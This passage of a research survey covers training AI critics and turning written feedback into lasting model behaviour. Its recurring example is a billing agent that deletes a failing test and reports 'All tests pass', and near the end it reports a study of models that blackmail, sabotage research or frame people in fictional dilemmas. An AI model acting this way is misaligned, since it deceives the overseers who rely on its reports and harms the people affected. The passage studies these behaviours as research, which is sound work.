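The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when we add the hint but keep the original reasoning, and the indirect effect is the change when we remove the hint but keep the reasoning it led to. Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 10%. If adding the hint alone raises this to 25% and substituting the new reasoning alone raises it to 40%, the direct effect is 15 percentage points and the indirect effect is 30.

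With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on every test, even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The reasoning therefore helped produce the answer rather than only justifying it afterwards. The pattern was less uniform in larger models. When Qwen3-32B received the hint in the metadata, its reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

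A notable weakness of the experiments is that the model used to detect mentions of the hint in the reasoning was often wrong. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. But Zaman and Srivastava repeated the ellipsis and unlearning tests on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

An indirect effect also does not make the reasoning a full account of the answer. A hint can lead a model to construct an argument for the hinted answer, and that argument can then contribute to the model giving that answer. Readers would see the argument but not the hint that prompted it. Similarly, labelling a report as written by a language model could make a critic search harder for faults. The faults it found would be real and would contribute to its verdict, but it might have overlooked the same faults in a report labelled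 as human-written.

How much the omission matters depends on what the critique is used for. If a critic reports that the billing agent deleted a test, and the log confirms it, the agent can restore the test whatever led the critic to flag it. But a developer comparing several agents needs to know whether the critic applies the same standard to all of them. The critiques can't show this even if every claim in them is true, so the developer has to change the labels or the tone and rerun the evaluation.

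## Learnable: whether a critique leads to a better revision

A critique can be true and well reasoned and still leave the billing agent unable to repair its report. It is learnable if a particular learner can use it to improve. The simplest test is to have the learner revise its response with the critique and without it, and compare the results:

$$\text{learnability}=\mathbb{E}[S(y_1)\mid x,y_0,c]-\mathbb{E}[S(y_1)\mid x,y_0].$$

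Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_0$ the first response, $c$ the critique, $y_1$ the learner's revision and $S$ a score for quality. Suppose the billing agent corrects its report 20% of the time when asked only to look again. Telling it to restore the deleted test raises this to 80%, a gain of 60 percentage points, while telling it that the report "gives a misleading picture" raises it to 25%, a gain of 5. If a more careful agent corrects its report 75% of the time without a critique, no critique can add more than 25 points, so the same critique can help one agent much more than another.

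In 2024, Huang and colleagues wrote that little research had explored which form of critique is easiest to learn from. Most experiments since then measure the immediate revision, and a few also train the learner on its revisions so that it does better without a critique.

### Accurate, thorough and convincing critiques that do not help

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a critique leads to a better revision. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic on about 10,000 critiques that had reached the right verdict on a mathematics solution. On problems from AIME, an American competition, training raised the critic's share of right verdicts on Qwen2.5-14B's solutions from 51.8% to 80.6%. Qwen solved 14.4% of the problems at the first attempt, 14.5% after reading the untrained critic's critiques and 15.0% after reading the trained critic's. The trained critic usually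 located the error, but then gave vague advice or restated the problem.

A more thorough critique can call for changes that the learner can't make. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) describes two critiques that Qwen3-8B was given to revise a martial-arts story. The first, from a critic of the same size, called for local changes such as adding a former rival, and the learner made most of them. The second, from Qwen3-32B, called for coordinated changes to the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending, but the learner made only a few isolated changes. A judge rated the larger model's critique higher (9.00 against 8.33 out of 10), but scored the learner's success in following it at 3.50, compared with 8.75 for the smaller model's. Kim and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it does not show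 how common the problem is.

People can also prefer critiques that don't lead to better revisions. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes one critic trained on pairs of critiques that a judge had ranked by quality. Human evaluators preferred its critiques to those of two models without this training, but the revisions that followed were about equally good for all three. The evaluators found the critic's analysis rich but its suggestions vague.

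### What each reward gives credit for

A developer who trains a critic with reinforcement learning can reward it for how good the critique looks, for how good the revision is, or for both judged together:

$$r_{\text{looks}}=Q(x,y_0,c),\qquad r_{\text{revision}}=P(y_1\succ y_0),\qquad r_{\text{joint}}=T(x,y_0,c,y_1).$$

$Q$ is the rating a judge gives the critique without seeing any revision. $P(y_1\succ y_0)$ is the probability that a judge who has not seen the critique prefers the revision to the original. $T$ is a rating by a judge who sees everything.

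Suppose a critic tells the billing agent to redesign how the program handles money, add tests for every currency and restructure its report around those tests. The critique is specific and comprehensive, so its $Q$ is high. The agent starts on the redesign, gets lost, and submits another report with the line "All tests pass."

Rewarding a critic for the quality of the revision avoids this mistake, but it can reward the critic for improvements its critique didn't ask for. For example, a critic complains that a report is too long. While shortening it, the agent rereads its log, notices the deleted test and restores it. The new report is much better, so the critic is rewarded for its complaint about length. Conversely, a critic that correctly points out the deleted test gets no reward if the agent makes serious rounding errors in the revision.

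Averaging over several revisions reduces this second kind of mistake. If the agent corrects its report 60% of the time after the complaint about length and 90% of the time after the correct critique, comparing one revision of each favours the correct critique in 36% of cases, favours the complaint in 6%, and ties in 58%. This signal is weak but correct on average, so more revisions make it more reliable. Averaging does not help if "check everything again" works as well as naming the deleted test. Both critiques would then earn the same reward, although a human supervisor would learn what the agent had done only from the one that names the test.

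### Rewarding the revision

Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO), the method of Yu and colleagues, averages in this way. For each response, a critic writes four critiques, and the learner writes five revisions for each critique. A judge compares every revision with the original in both orders. The utility of critique $c_i$ is

$$\mathrm{CU}(c_i)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathrm{PS}(y_{ij},y_0),$$

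where $M$ is the number of revisions and PS is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. Training then minimises

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(c_i)}{p(c_i)}+\log Z-\frac{\mathrm{CU}(c_i)}{\beta}\right)^2,\qquad Z=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\mathrm{CU}(c_i)/\beta},$$

where $p_\theta$ is the critic in training, $p$ the critic before training and $N$ the number of critiques. With $\beta=0.5$ and utilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the loss reaches zero when the best critique has become 1.9 times as likely as before and the worst 0.4 times as likely. If all four have the same utility, the loss is already zero, so a learner that improves equally after any critique teaches the critic nothing.

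The team trained critics on conversation, summaries, general questions, mathematics and code. Training raised Llama 3 8B's average utility as a critic from 75.8% to 84.3% on new prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Training the same model on the apparent quality of critiques instead lowered it to 72.9%. Revisions written without a critique averaged 72.6%. A score of 50% would mean that revising made no difference, so revising without a critique produced about two-thirds of the improvement measured with the trained critic.

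GPT-4 may favor the same kinds of answers as Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that supplied the reward, but the RCO critic also led to better revisions on tests with an answer key. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the learners got 42.1% right at first, 54.4% after revising alone, 60.8% with the critic trained on how its critiques looked, and 71.0% with the RCO critic. However, three of the five learners belonged to the older Llama 2 family, and the critic could probably have solved many of these problems itself and passed the answers on.

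### Why critics learn to judge before they learn to help

A critic that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones has to guess when to object, and the reward determines which way it guesses. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, demonstrated this on mathematics problems. Let $z_0$ be 1 if the learner's first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $z_1$ the same for its revision. They tried three rewards:

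- the revision's correctness, $z_1$
- the change in correctness, $z_1-z_0$
- a reward for correction, which pays 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 if the revision is wrong

With either of the first two rewards, the critic became too conservative and encouraged the learner to keep its answers. With the reward for correction, it became too aggressive and led the learner to change right answers. In every run, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

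For example, suppose 30% of the answers are wrong and the critic cannot tell which. When the critic approves, the learner changes nothing. When it objects, the learner corrects 40% of its wrong answers but makes 30% of its right answers wrong. Under the reward for a correct revision, always approving earns 0.70 on average and always objecting earns 0.61. Under the reward for correction, always approving earns 0.14 and always objecting earns 0.22. A critic that objected only to wrong answers would earn more than either under both rewards, 0.82 and 0.26.

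Xi and colleagues therefore train in two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward of 1 whenever its verdict on the learner's first answer is right, and the revision does not count. In the second, it earns

$$z_1+0.2\,r_{\text{verdict}},$$

where $r_{\text{verdict}}$ is the first stage's reward, and a penalty keeps it close to the critic that the first stage produced.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 36.9% without a critic and 48.6% after revising with this one. The strongest earlier method, which rewarded only the revision, reached 46.1%. The gain in verdict accuracy was much larger, from 69.3% with the earlier method to 82.8% with this one. Skipping the first stage, which rewards right verdicts, lowered the revised score by only one point on MATH, to 47.6%, and by about three points on a multiple-choice test, perhaps because the second stage also rewards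 right verdicts. Removing the verdict reward from the second stage lowered the MATH score to 47.3%. The evidence for rewarding verdicts in the second stage is therefore about as good as the evidence for rewarding them first, and neither effect is large.

Tang and colleagues use the same order, rewarding the revision only if the critic has correctly rejected a wrong solution. On AIME, rewarding verdicts alone raised Qwen2.5-14B's revised score to 18.5%, and adding the reward for revisions raised it to 21.2%. For a stronger reasoning model, adding the reward for revisions gained about one point on the 2025 problems and nothing on the 2024 ones.

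A critic can also earn this reward by revealing the answer in its critique. Tang and colleagues removed critiques that might do this from the data they used to prepare the critic, but the later reward does not penalise it. In mathematics, a leaked answer makes the revision look like the result of good criticism when the critic has solved the problem itself.

### Larger critics and larger learners

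Stories and research reports have no answer key, so a judge has to decide whether a revision is better and whether the critique caused the improvement. Before training any critic, Kim and colleagues measured the effect of enlarging only the critic or only the learner. They used 1,000 requests from WritingBench, a test of writing for many purposes. The table gives the range of average changes on 10-point scales.

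| Change | Rated quality of the critique | How well the learner followed it | Improvement from revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic, same learner (5 comparisons) | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| Larger learner, same critique (4 comparisons) | No change | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

Larger critics always wrote better-looking critiques, but two of the five learners followed these critiques less closely, and the responses improved only slightly more. Larger learners followed the same critique much better and improved their responses more.

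Part of the larger learners' advantage may not come from the critique. They were revising a smaller model's text, and as better writers they would probably have improved it without a critique. The comparison has no condition that tests this.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) includes that condition and finds the opposite pattern. On deliberately damaged responses, feedback raised a large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and a small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. The small model gained more because it had more left to repair. Feedback made up for about 68% of the cases the large model missed on its own and 61% of those the small model missed. Both results are compatible with larger models being somewhat better at using criticism and needing it less.

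*Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models often fail to incorporate external feedback, even when it is good. It rules out the models' confidence, the difficulty of the reasoning and their familiarity with the data as explanations. Changing how the models sampled their answers helped only a little.

### Judging the critique and the revision together

Kim and colleagues' own reward, TAISCORE (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score), is of the joint kind. The judge, gpt-oss-120B, sees the request, the response, the critique and the revision. It first gives four scores:

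- whether the critique names a real and important weakness
- whether the learner followed it
- whether the revision improved in that respect
- whether the critique and the revision stay true to the original request

It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the reward. The critic writes four critiques of the same response, the same learner revises the response using each one, and GRPO makes the higher-scoring critiques more likely.

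In the billing example, the complaint about length should now score poorly even if the agent happened to restore the test, because length was not an important weakness. The proposed redesign should also score poorly, because the agent did not carry it out. The judge still has to infer from the text what caused the improvement, because it has no revision written without the critique to compare against.

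Kim and colleagues did run that comparison when they tested the finished critics. Qwen3-8B used different kinds of feedback to revise the same responses, which had an average WritingBench score of 72.33.

| Feedback | Score after revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve | 73.30 | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every response | 73.34 | 1.01 |
| A TAISCORE critic's critique of some other response | 72.88 | 0.55 |
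| Untrained 120B critic | 73.82 | 1.49 |
| 8B critic rewarded for how critiques look | 74.23 | 1.90 |
| 8B critic rewarded for the revision | 74.44 | 2.11 |
| 8B critic rewarded with TAISCORE | 75.11 | 2.78 |

The learner improved by about one point when it revised without a critique. That is a third of its gain with the TAISCORE critic and two-thirds of its gain with the 120B critic. The rest of the gain depends on the critique addressing the particular response, since the learner did worse with a critique of a different response than with none. By the definition at the start of this section, the TAISCORE critic's feedback added 1.81 points and the 120B critic's added 0.52.

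A model can improve its responses without good criticism, which makes other results harder to interpret. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a 3.8-billion-parameter model criticise a 14-billion-parameter one on IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit. The larger model satisfied 61.6% of requests at the first attempt and 72.1% after revising. When Jin and colleagues instead supplied critiques chosen, where possible, because they had turned a right response into a wrong one, the larger model still reached 68.3%, so most of the gain did not depend on a good critique. On AIME, a weak critic raised a stronger model's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two more problems out of 60.

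### Training the critic and the learner in turn

As a learner improves, old critiques may become redundant, and it may become able to use ones that were too hard before. Kim and colleagues therefore trained the critic and the learner alternately for three rounds. In each round, they trained the critic on 2,000 requests with the current learner. They then had the learner revise its responses with the new critic's help, and trained it with DPO on 2,000 pairs in which a judge preferred the revision to the original. The scores below are for the learner's first responses after this training, written without a critique.

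| Critic used to train Qwen3-8B | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None (the learner before training) | 72.33 |
| Rewarded for how critiques look | 75.18 |
| Untrained 120B | 75.41 |
| Rewarded for the revision | 75.63 |
| Rewarded with TAISCORE | 75.96 |
| Rewarded with TAISCORE, trained in turn with the learner | 76.72 |

The TAISCORE critic also beat the 120B critic on a second writing benchmark and on DeepResearch-Gym, which tests research reports. On DeepResearch-Gym, the learner's reports initially covered 71.9% of the expected key points. This share rose to 73.5% with the 120B critic, 75.2% with the TAISCORE critic and 76.1% with alternating training.

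The differences between rewards are small compared with the gain from training with any critic. Kim and colleagues did not train a learner on revisions it had made without a critique, so some of that gain might not require a critic. It is also unclear why taking turns helped. The learner that took turns with its critic trained three times on fresh responses, while the others trained once, on 6,000 pairs. The additional training on fresh responses could help even if the critic never changed.

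Model judges supplied the reward, selected the training pairs and scored the results. To check the reward, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 revisions with the same instructions. When both judges had a preference between two critiques of the same response, they agreed 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The human evaluation is more reassuring, and it showed clear preferences, although the sample was small. Three students compared responses to 50 WritingBench requests without knowing which model had written them. By majority vote, they preferred the TAISCORE-trained learner to the original in 42 cases and the original in 3. They also preferred it to the learner trained with the 120B critic by 35 to 7, and preferred alternating training to a single round by 36 to 5.

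A critic trained for one learner can also help another. Kim and colleagues used TAISCORE to train three 8B critics, each for a different learner, and then used each one to train Qwen3-8B. The critic trained for Qwen3-8B raised that model's score by 3.63 points, the one for Qwen3-4B by 2.75 and the one for Llama 3.2 3B by 2.29. The untrained 120B critic raised it by 3.08, so only the 8B critic trained for Qwen3-8B did better than the larger one. A company that replaces its coding agent may therefore have to retrain its critic.

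### Reasons, suggestions and rewrites

A critique can explain a fault or propose a repair, and *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on whether it needs both. The paper trains one model to write criteria for a particular answer. For each criterion, a second model gives a score and a reason, suggests a specific change and rewrites the answer. In the billing example, the reason might be that the report hides a failed test, and the suggestion might be to add a sentence that names it. Both models learn by imitating examples from GPT-5 rather than by reinforcement learning, and the second was trained on about 1.2 million examples.

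When Du and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on all four parts, 73.5% of its rewrites were better than the original. This fell to 60.5% when they left out the reasons and to 61.6% when they left out the suggestions. A model trained only to rewrite reached 62.4%, so neither the reasons nor the suggestions helped without the other.

Training made less difference overall. After training, a 7-billion-parameter version improved 73.2% of answers and made 6.7% worse, compared with 69.5% and 10.8% before. GPT-5 wrote the training examples and also judged the rewrites, which may favour a model that has learned GPT-5's preferences. It judged each rewrite on one criterion at a time, so a clearer answer with a new mistake could count as an improvement. The questions were mostly mathematics and general reasoning. The same model wrote the critiques and the rewrites, so the results do not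 show whether a separate learner could use its suggestions.

### A critic trained for safety

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, applied the idea to safety at Meta. Their learner should refuse to produce harmful content but still answer harmless questions that sound suspicious, such as "How can I steal someone's heart?" The critic labels each response as unsafe, as an unnecessary refusal, or as neither. If it finds a fault, it writes feedback and the learner tries again. Its reward is

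$$\alpha\,(R_1-R_0)\,\ell+\lambda\,\ell+\gamma f,$$

where $R_0$ and $R_1$ are 1 if the original and revised responses are both safe and helpful enough to avoid an unnecessary refusal, and 0 otherwise. The term $\ell$ is 1 if the critic's labels are right, $f$ is 1 if its output has the required form, and the Greek letters are weights. Improving the response earns nothing if the labels were wrong. When Zhang and colleagues removed this condition, the labels became less accurate during training, much as the verdicts did in Xi and colleagues' experiments.

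In the first stage of training, the critic learns with a fixed learner. In the second, both train together, with $\lambda$ set to zero to remove the separate reward for labels. Most responses are acceptable by this point, so that reward could teach the critic to approve nearly everything. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over several test sets.

| Set-up | Unsafe responses to attacks | Refusals of harmless requests |
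|---|---|---|
| Learner alone, untrained | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Learner alone, trained | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Untrained critic, untrained learner | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| True labels as a standard sentence, untrained learner | 7.0% | 16.6% |
| Trained critic, untrained learner | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| Critic and learner trained together | 3.7% | 7.6% |

In the fourth row, the feedback was always true but never detailed. A standard sentence told the learner to avoid unsafe content or to avoid refusing, whichever applied. This worked well against attacks but less well against unnecessary refusals, where even an untrained critic's written feedback did better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model needs a reason before it will answer a request that looks risky. They compare the standard sentence with the fully trained pair, but the learner in that pair had also been trained, so the comparison overstates the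 value of detail. When the learner was untrained in both cases, the trained critic beat the standard sentence by about two points on each measure.

Rewarding the critic for the final response instead of the improvement raised unsafe responses from 3.7% to 8.4% and lowered unnecessary refusals from 7.6% to 6.7%. All these rewards relied on labels from a language model, so the critic learned what that model classifies as harmful.

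This is closer to alignment than stories or mathematics, but it concerns harmful content and refusals. It provides little evidence about whether a critic could get the billing agent to report its work honestly, for which the critic would need the log as well as the reply. Some of the trained critic's feedback also went beyond criticism and quoted the reply the learner should give. Such feedback is easy for a learner to use, but a critic can write it only if it already knows the right reply.

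## Turning criticism into lasting behaviour

Suppose the billing agent reads the critique, restores the deleted test and corrects its report. A week later it works on a shipping program, another test fails, and there is no critic. If the agent again deletes the test and writes "All tests pass", the critique improved one report but didn't change the agent's behaviour. For the change to last, it has to be in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, so that its first response improves without a critique.

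Training a model to revise its answers does not reliably turn criticism into lasting behaviour. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer, read a critique by a much larger model and answer again, and used GRPO to reward both answers. The model's second answers improved, but on most tasks its first answers were only about as good as those of a model trained with ordinary GRPO, without critiques.

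### From the text of a critique to the weights

The simplest route is to train the learner on its revised answers. Anthropic did this in 2022 with Constitutional AI, named after the list of written principles that guided it. A model answered requests designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised each answer in the light of a principle, and rewrote it, several times over. Anthropic then trained a model on the requests and the rewrites by minimising

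$$-\log p_\theta(y_1\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the request and $y_1$ the revised answer. In a second stage, a model chose the better of two answers by the same kind of principle, and these choices supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Cao and colleagues class the method among those that need no training signal from outside the model, although people wrote the principles.

The critique does not appear in the formula, so it affects the weights only through the rewrite. Anthropic reported that criticising an answer before rewriting it helped smaller models but made little difference to larger ones.

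A developer can also turn each revision into a preference pair for DPO, with the revision preferred and the original rejected, as Kim and colleagues did for writing tasks. This also trains the learner on what to avoid. But if the corrected billing report is shorter and more formal as well as honest, DPO reinforces all three differences.

Another option is to convert the critique into rewards for parts of the response. If $s_k$ is the $k$-th sentence, $s_{<k}$ the text before it and $r_k$ its reward, training minimises

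$$-\sum_k r_k\log p_\theta(s_k\mid x,s_{<k}).$$

The sentence "All tests pass" might get a score of −1, and an accurate description of the new rounding code might get 1. These scores locate the fault but don't show the agent what to write instead. Song and colleagues object that such methods reduce the text to the same kind of numbers that ordinary reinforcement learning uses.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, keep the text. They train the learner to reproduce each response $y_0$ given the request and the feedback $c$ that the response received:

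$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y_0\mid x,c)\big].$$

The learner picks up which responses attract which comments. To get a good response, the user puts praise such as "correct and clear" in front of the request. In the ideal case, the model then writes response $y$ with probability

$$p_\theta(y\mid x,c^+)\propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p(c^+\mid x,y),$$

where $c^+$ is the praise, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model before training, and $p(c^+\mid x,y)$ the chance that the response would earn that praise. Suppose 10% of the billing agent's reports are honest, and a critic praises 80% of honest reports and 20% of dishonest ones. With praise in the prompt, 0.08/0.26, or 31%, of the reports would be honest. Luo and colleagues then collect feedback on the new responses and train again, which in this example would raise the share to 64%. If the critic praised both kinds equally often,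 the share would stay at 10%.

The first stage of training changed the model's weights, but the improved behaviour still depended on a cue in the prompt. The model solved 68.5% of problems in MATH500, a set of competition problems, when the prompt contained praise, but only 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism. Before training, it solved 63.8%. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that models trained to take critiques as input may learn to follow even incorrect ones.

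### Learning from a copy that has seen the feedback

Several methods from 2026 use self-distillation to remove the need for a cue. Distillation trains one model to imitate another, called the teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the model being trained, with extra information in its prompt.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version SDPO. It works as follows:

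1. The learner answers a request and receives feedback, such as an error message from a program.
2. The copy reads the feedback and goes through the learner's original answer word by word. It does not write a new answer. At each point, it estimates how likely every possible next word is, given the feedback.
3. Training moves the learner's own estimates, made without the feedback, towards the copy's.

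If $f$ is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ the answer up to position $t$, the loss is

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big),$$

with the copy's estimates held fixed during each update. Suppose the billing agent gives "pass" a 90% chance after the words "All tests", and the copy that has read the critique gives it 10%. The advantage for that word is $\log(0.1/0.9)$, or about −2.2. Words that the critique does not affect get an advantage near zero, whereas GRPO would give every word in the report the same advantage.

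In Song and colleagues' version, the model reads the critique and writes a new answer, and the learner trains on that answer as if it had written it without help. The update is proportional to

$$\big(R(x,y_1)-\bar R_0\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_1\mid x),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\bar R_0$ the average reward of the first attempts. If one of four first attempts was right and all four revisions are, each revision gets an advantage of 0.75. Comparing the revisions with one another, as GRPO normally would, gives zero for all of them, so the learner would get no signal just when the critiques worked best.

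In a second method, Song and colleagues trained the learner to predict the critique of its own answer. This adds $-\log p_\theta(c\mid x,y_0)$ to the loss, so the critique's words become training data.

### How much information reaches the learner

A preference between two responses carries at most one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. A preference that the learner could already predict with 90% confidence carries about 0.47 bits. A critique that identifies one faulty sentence among 32 can carry five bits, and naming one of eight possible repairs can add three more. The learner benefits only if the critique is true and the training method preserves this information.

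| Route | What the billing agent trains on | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Revised answers | The corrected report | What was wrong with the original |
| Preference pairs | The corrected report ranked above the original | Which difference mattered |
| Rewards for parts | A low reward for "All tests pass" | What to write instead |
| Feedback in the prompt | The original report, together with the critique | A corrected report, unless the agent happens to write one |
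| Self-distillation | The copy's word choices after reading the critique | Any advice the copy cannot apply |

Richer feedback does not always help. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) measured how well different kinds of feedback in HelpSteer3 could recover the annotators' overall preference. Binary choices contained most of the necessary information, and scores and written comments added little, which is unsurprising because the target was itself a preference. The comments were more useful for explaining why annotators disagreed or gave a particular score. The survey concludes that binary choices are often enough to teach a general preference, but that locating a faulty step needs richer feedback.

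Text feedback should help most when the learner never succeeds, because GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer in a group fails. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) took training problems that models had failed in all four attempts after reinforcement learning, and asked the models to revise their answers using critiques. The models corrected some of the answers, even when the critique was only a verdict of right or wrong. Such a verdict contains no more information than the reward, so some of the benefit came from trying again knowing that the first answer was wrong.

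### Text against scores in experiments

Luo and colleagues made the fairest comparison by taking the text and the scores from the same source, GPT-5-nano, which commented on each answer and scored it. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on the comments and others on the scores, using GRPO. On five mathematics tests, the copy trained on comments averaged 38.7% and the best one trained on scores averaged 38.4%. On three tests of general reasoning, the averages were 47.8% and 47.5%. Training on comments therefore did as well as GRPO, a mature method, but had no clear advantage over it. In a smaller run, replacing comments in the style of a professional reviewer with casual remarks lowered the mathematics average from 35.3% to 32.8%.

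Written feedback was much more useful than scores for training a judge. In Ye and Benton's experiment, the judge trained only on scores had 20,000 expert assessments at the start and 10,000 more in each round, but the learner still exploited it easily. The judge trained only on written feedback held up better with 3,000 at the start and 1,500 more in each round. Part of the difference may be because one judge predicted a number directly, while the other wrote out its reasoning first. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

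Song and colleagues report the largest gains for text. The table shows scores for first answers, written without a critique. The last two rows are ratings from 1 to 10, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO on both attempts | Self-distillation | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
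| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains were largest where the test closely resembled the training tasks. On WritingBench, a learner trained only on stories still improved somewhat on other kinds of writing. The text of the critiques also mattered. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500.

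However, the critic was Qwen3-235B, about 29 times the size of the learner, and its critiques could pass on knowledge that the learner lacked. The learner trained with ordinary GRPO received no critiques, but the one trained with GRPO on both attempts did, so the last three columns give a better comparison of training methods. They still do not show what a critic no stronger than the learner could achieve.

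### When self-distillation fails on new problems

Hübotter and colleagues reported that Qwen3-8B solved 48.8% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench when trained with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. The feedback consisted of error messages, failed tests and the model's own successful solutions, not comments from a critic. The result at first seemed to show that even error messages could work better than scalar rewards, but even in this study, the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested did worse with SDPO than with GRPO.

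Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* that the study had trained and tested the models on the same problems, holding back only some of each problem's test cases. They split the problems in half and trained three models on one half. On the other half, GRPO raised scores by 2.6 to 4.9 points, while SDPO lowered them by 0.5 to 9.9. On the training problems, SDPO produced large gains even on test cases the models had not seen, so the models had learned to solve those problems without getting better at programming in general.

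Science questions showed a similar pattern. Training Qwen3-8B on biology raised its biology score from about 30% to just over 50% with both methods. But its physics score fell from 59.2% to 37.8% with SDPO, while it stayed at about 60% with GRPO. Across the four sciences, training on one subject with SDPO lowered the average score in the other areas by 7 to 17 points.

The theory behind self-distillation suggests why. If the copy favoured good answers in exactly the right proportion,

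$$p^*(y\mid x)\propto p_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

then imitating it would move the weights in the same direction as maximising the reward. Adhinarta and colleagues compared the first update of each method with the update that would most improve the reward on new programming problems. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite, was 0.12 for GRPO and −0.17 for SDPO on Qwen3-8B. For the other two models, SDPO's update was closer to neutral but still less well aligned than GRPO's. SDPO imitates the copy whether or not its advice is good, whereas Song and colleagues' method checks each revision against the reward. That may be why theirs did better, but no experiment here compares the two directly.

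The extra information may not be the source of the gains. In a related method, a copy of the model that reasons at length and sees the correct solution teaches a learner that answers directly. On competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B scored 33.1% after this training, 33.2% when the copy saw the solution to a different problem, and 44.6% when the copy saw no solution. The learner had mostly learned to reason at length, as the copy did. The same check is worth running when training a model on critiques, by substituting critiques of other responses.

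Self-distillation can also stop a model from expressing useful doubt. Hübotter and colleagues welcomed SDPO's shorter answers, with fewer interruptions such as "Wait" and "Hmm". But *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that suppressing expressions of uncertainty too strongly can make reasoning substantially worse, even when the model trains only on correct solutions. It could also make an agent less likely to admit when it is unsure of its work, though neither paper tested this.

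Other researchers have proposed fixes. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) found that SDPO did better than GRPO on science questions but worse at tool use with one model, and corrected the reward to recover the lost performance. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) trains the copy to use the feedback better. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) found only modest gains for agents and, like Song and colleagues, also trains the model to predict the feedback.

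### Whether alignment training carries over

Failing to carry over matters more in alignment than in programming, because developers cannot train a model on every situation in which it might misbehave. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic. Their test puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to achieve its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. The team then trained it on different sets of examples:

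| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind, with better ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% or less |

To get better ethical reasoning, the researchers generated the examples with instructions about honesty and respect for rules, then removed the instructions before training. Both sets of 30 million tokens showed an AI behaving well, so the large difference between them came from how the AI explained its choice.

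In the advice examples, unlike in the test, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. Even so, training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like those in the test. The model trained on them also did best on a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour, while training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on test-like dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

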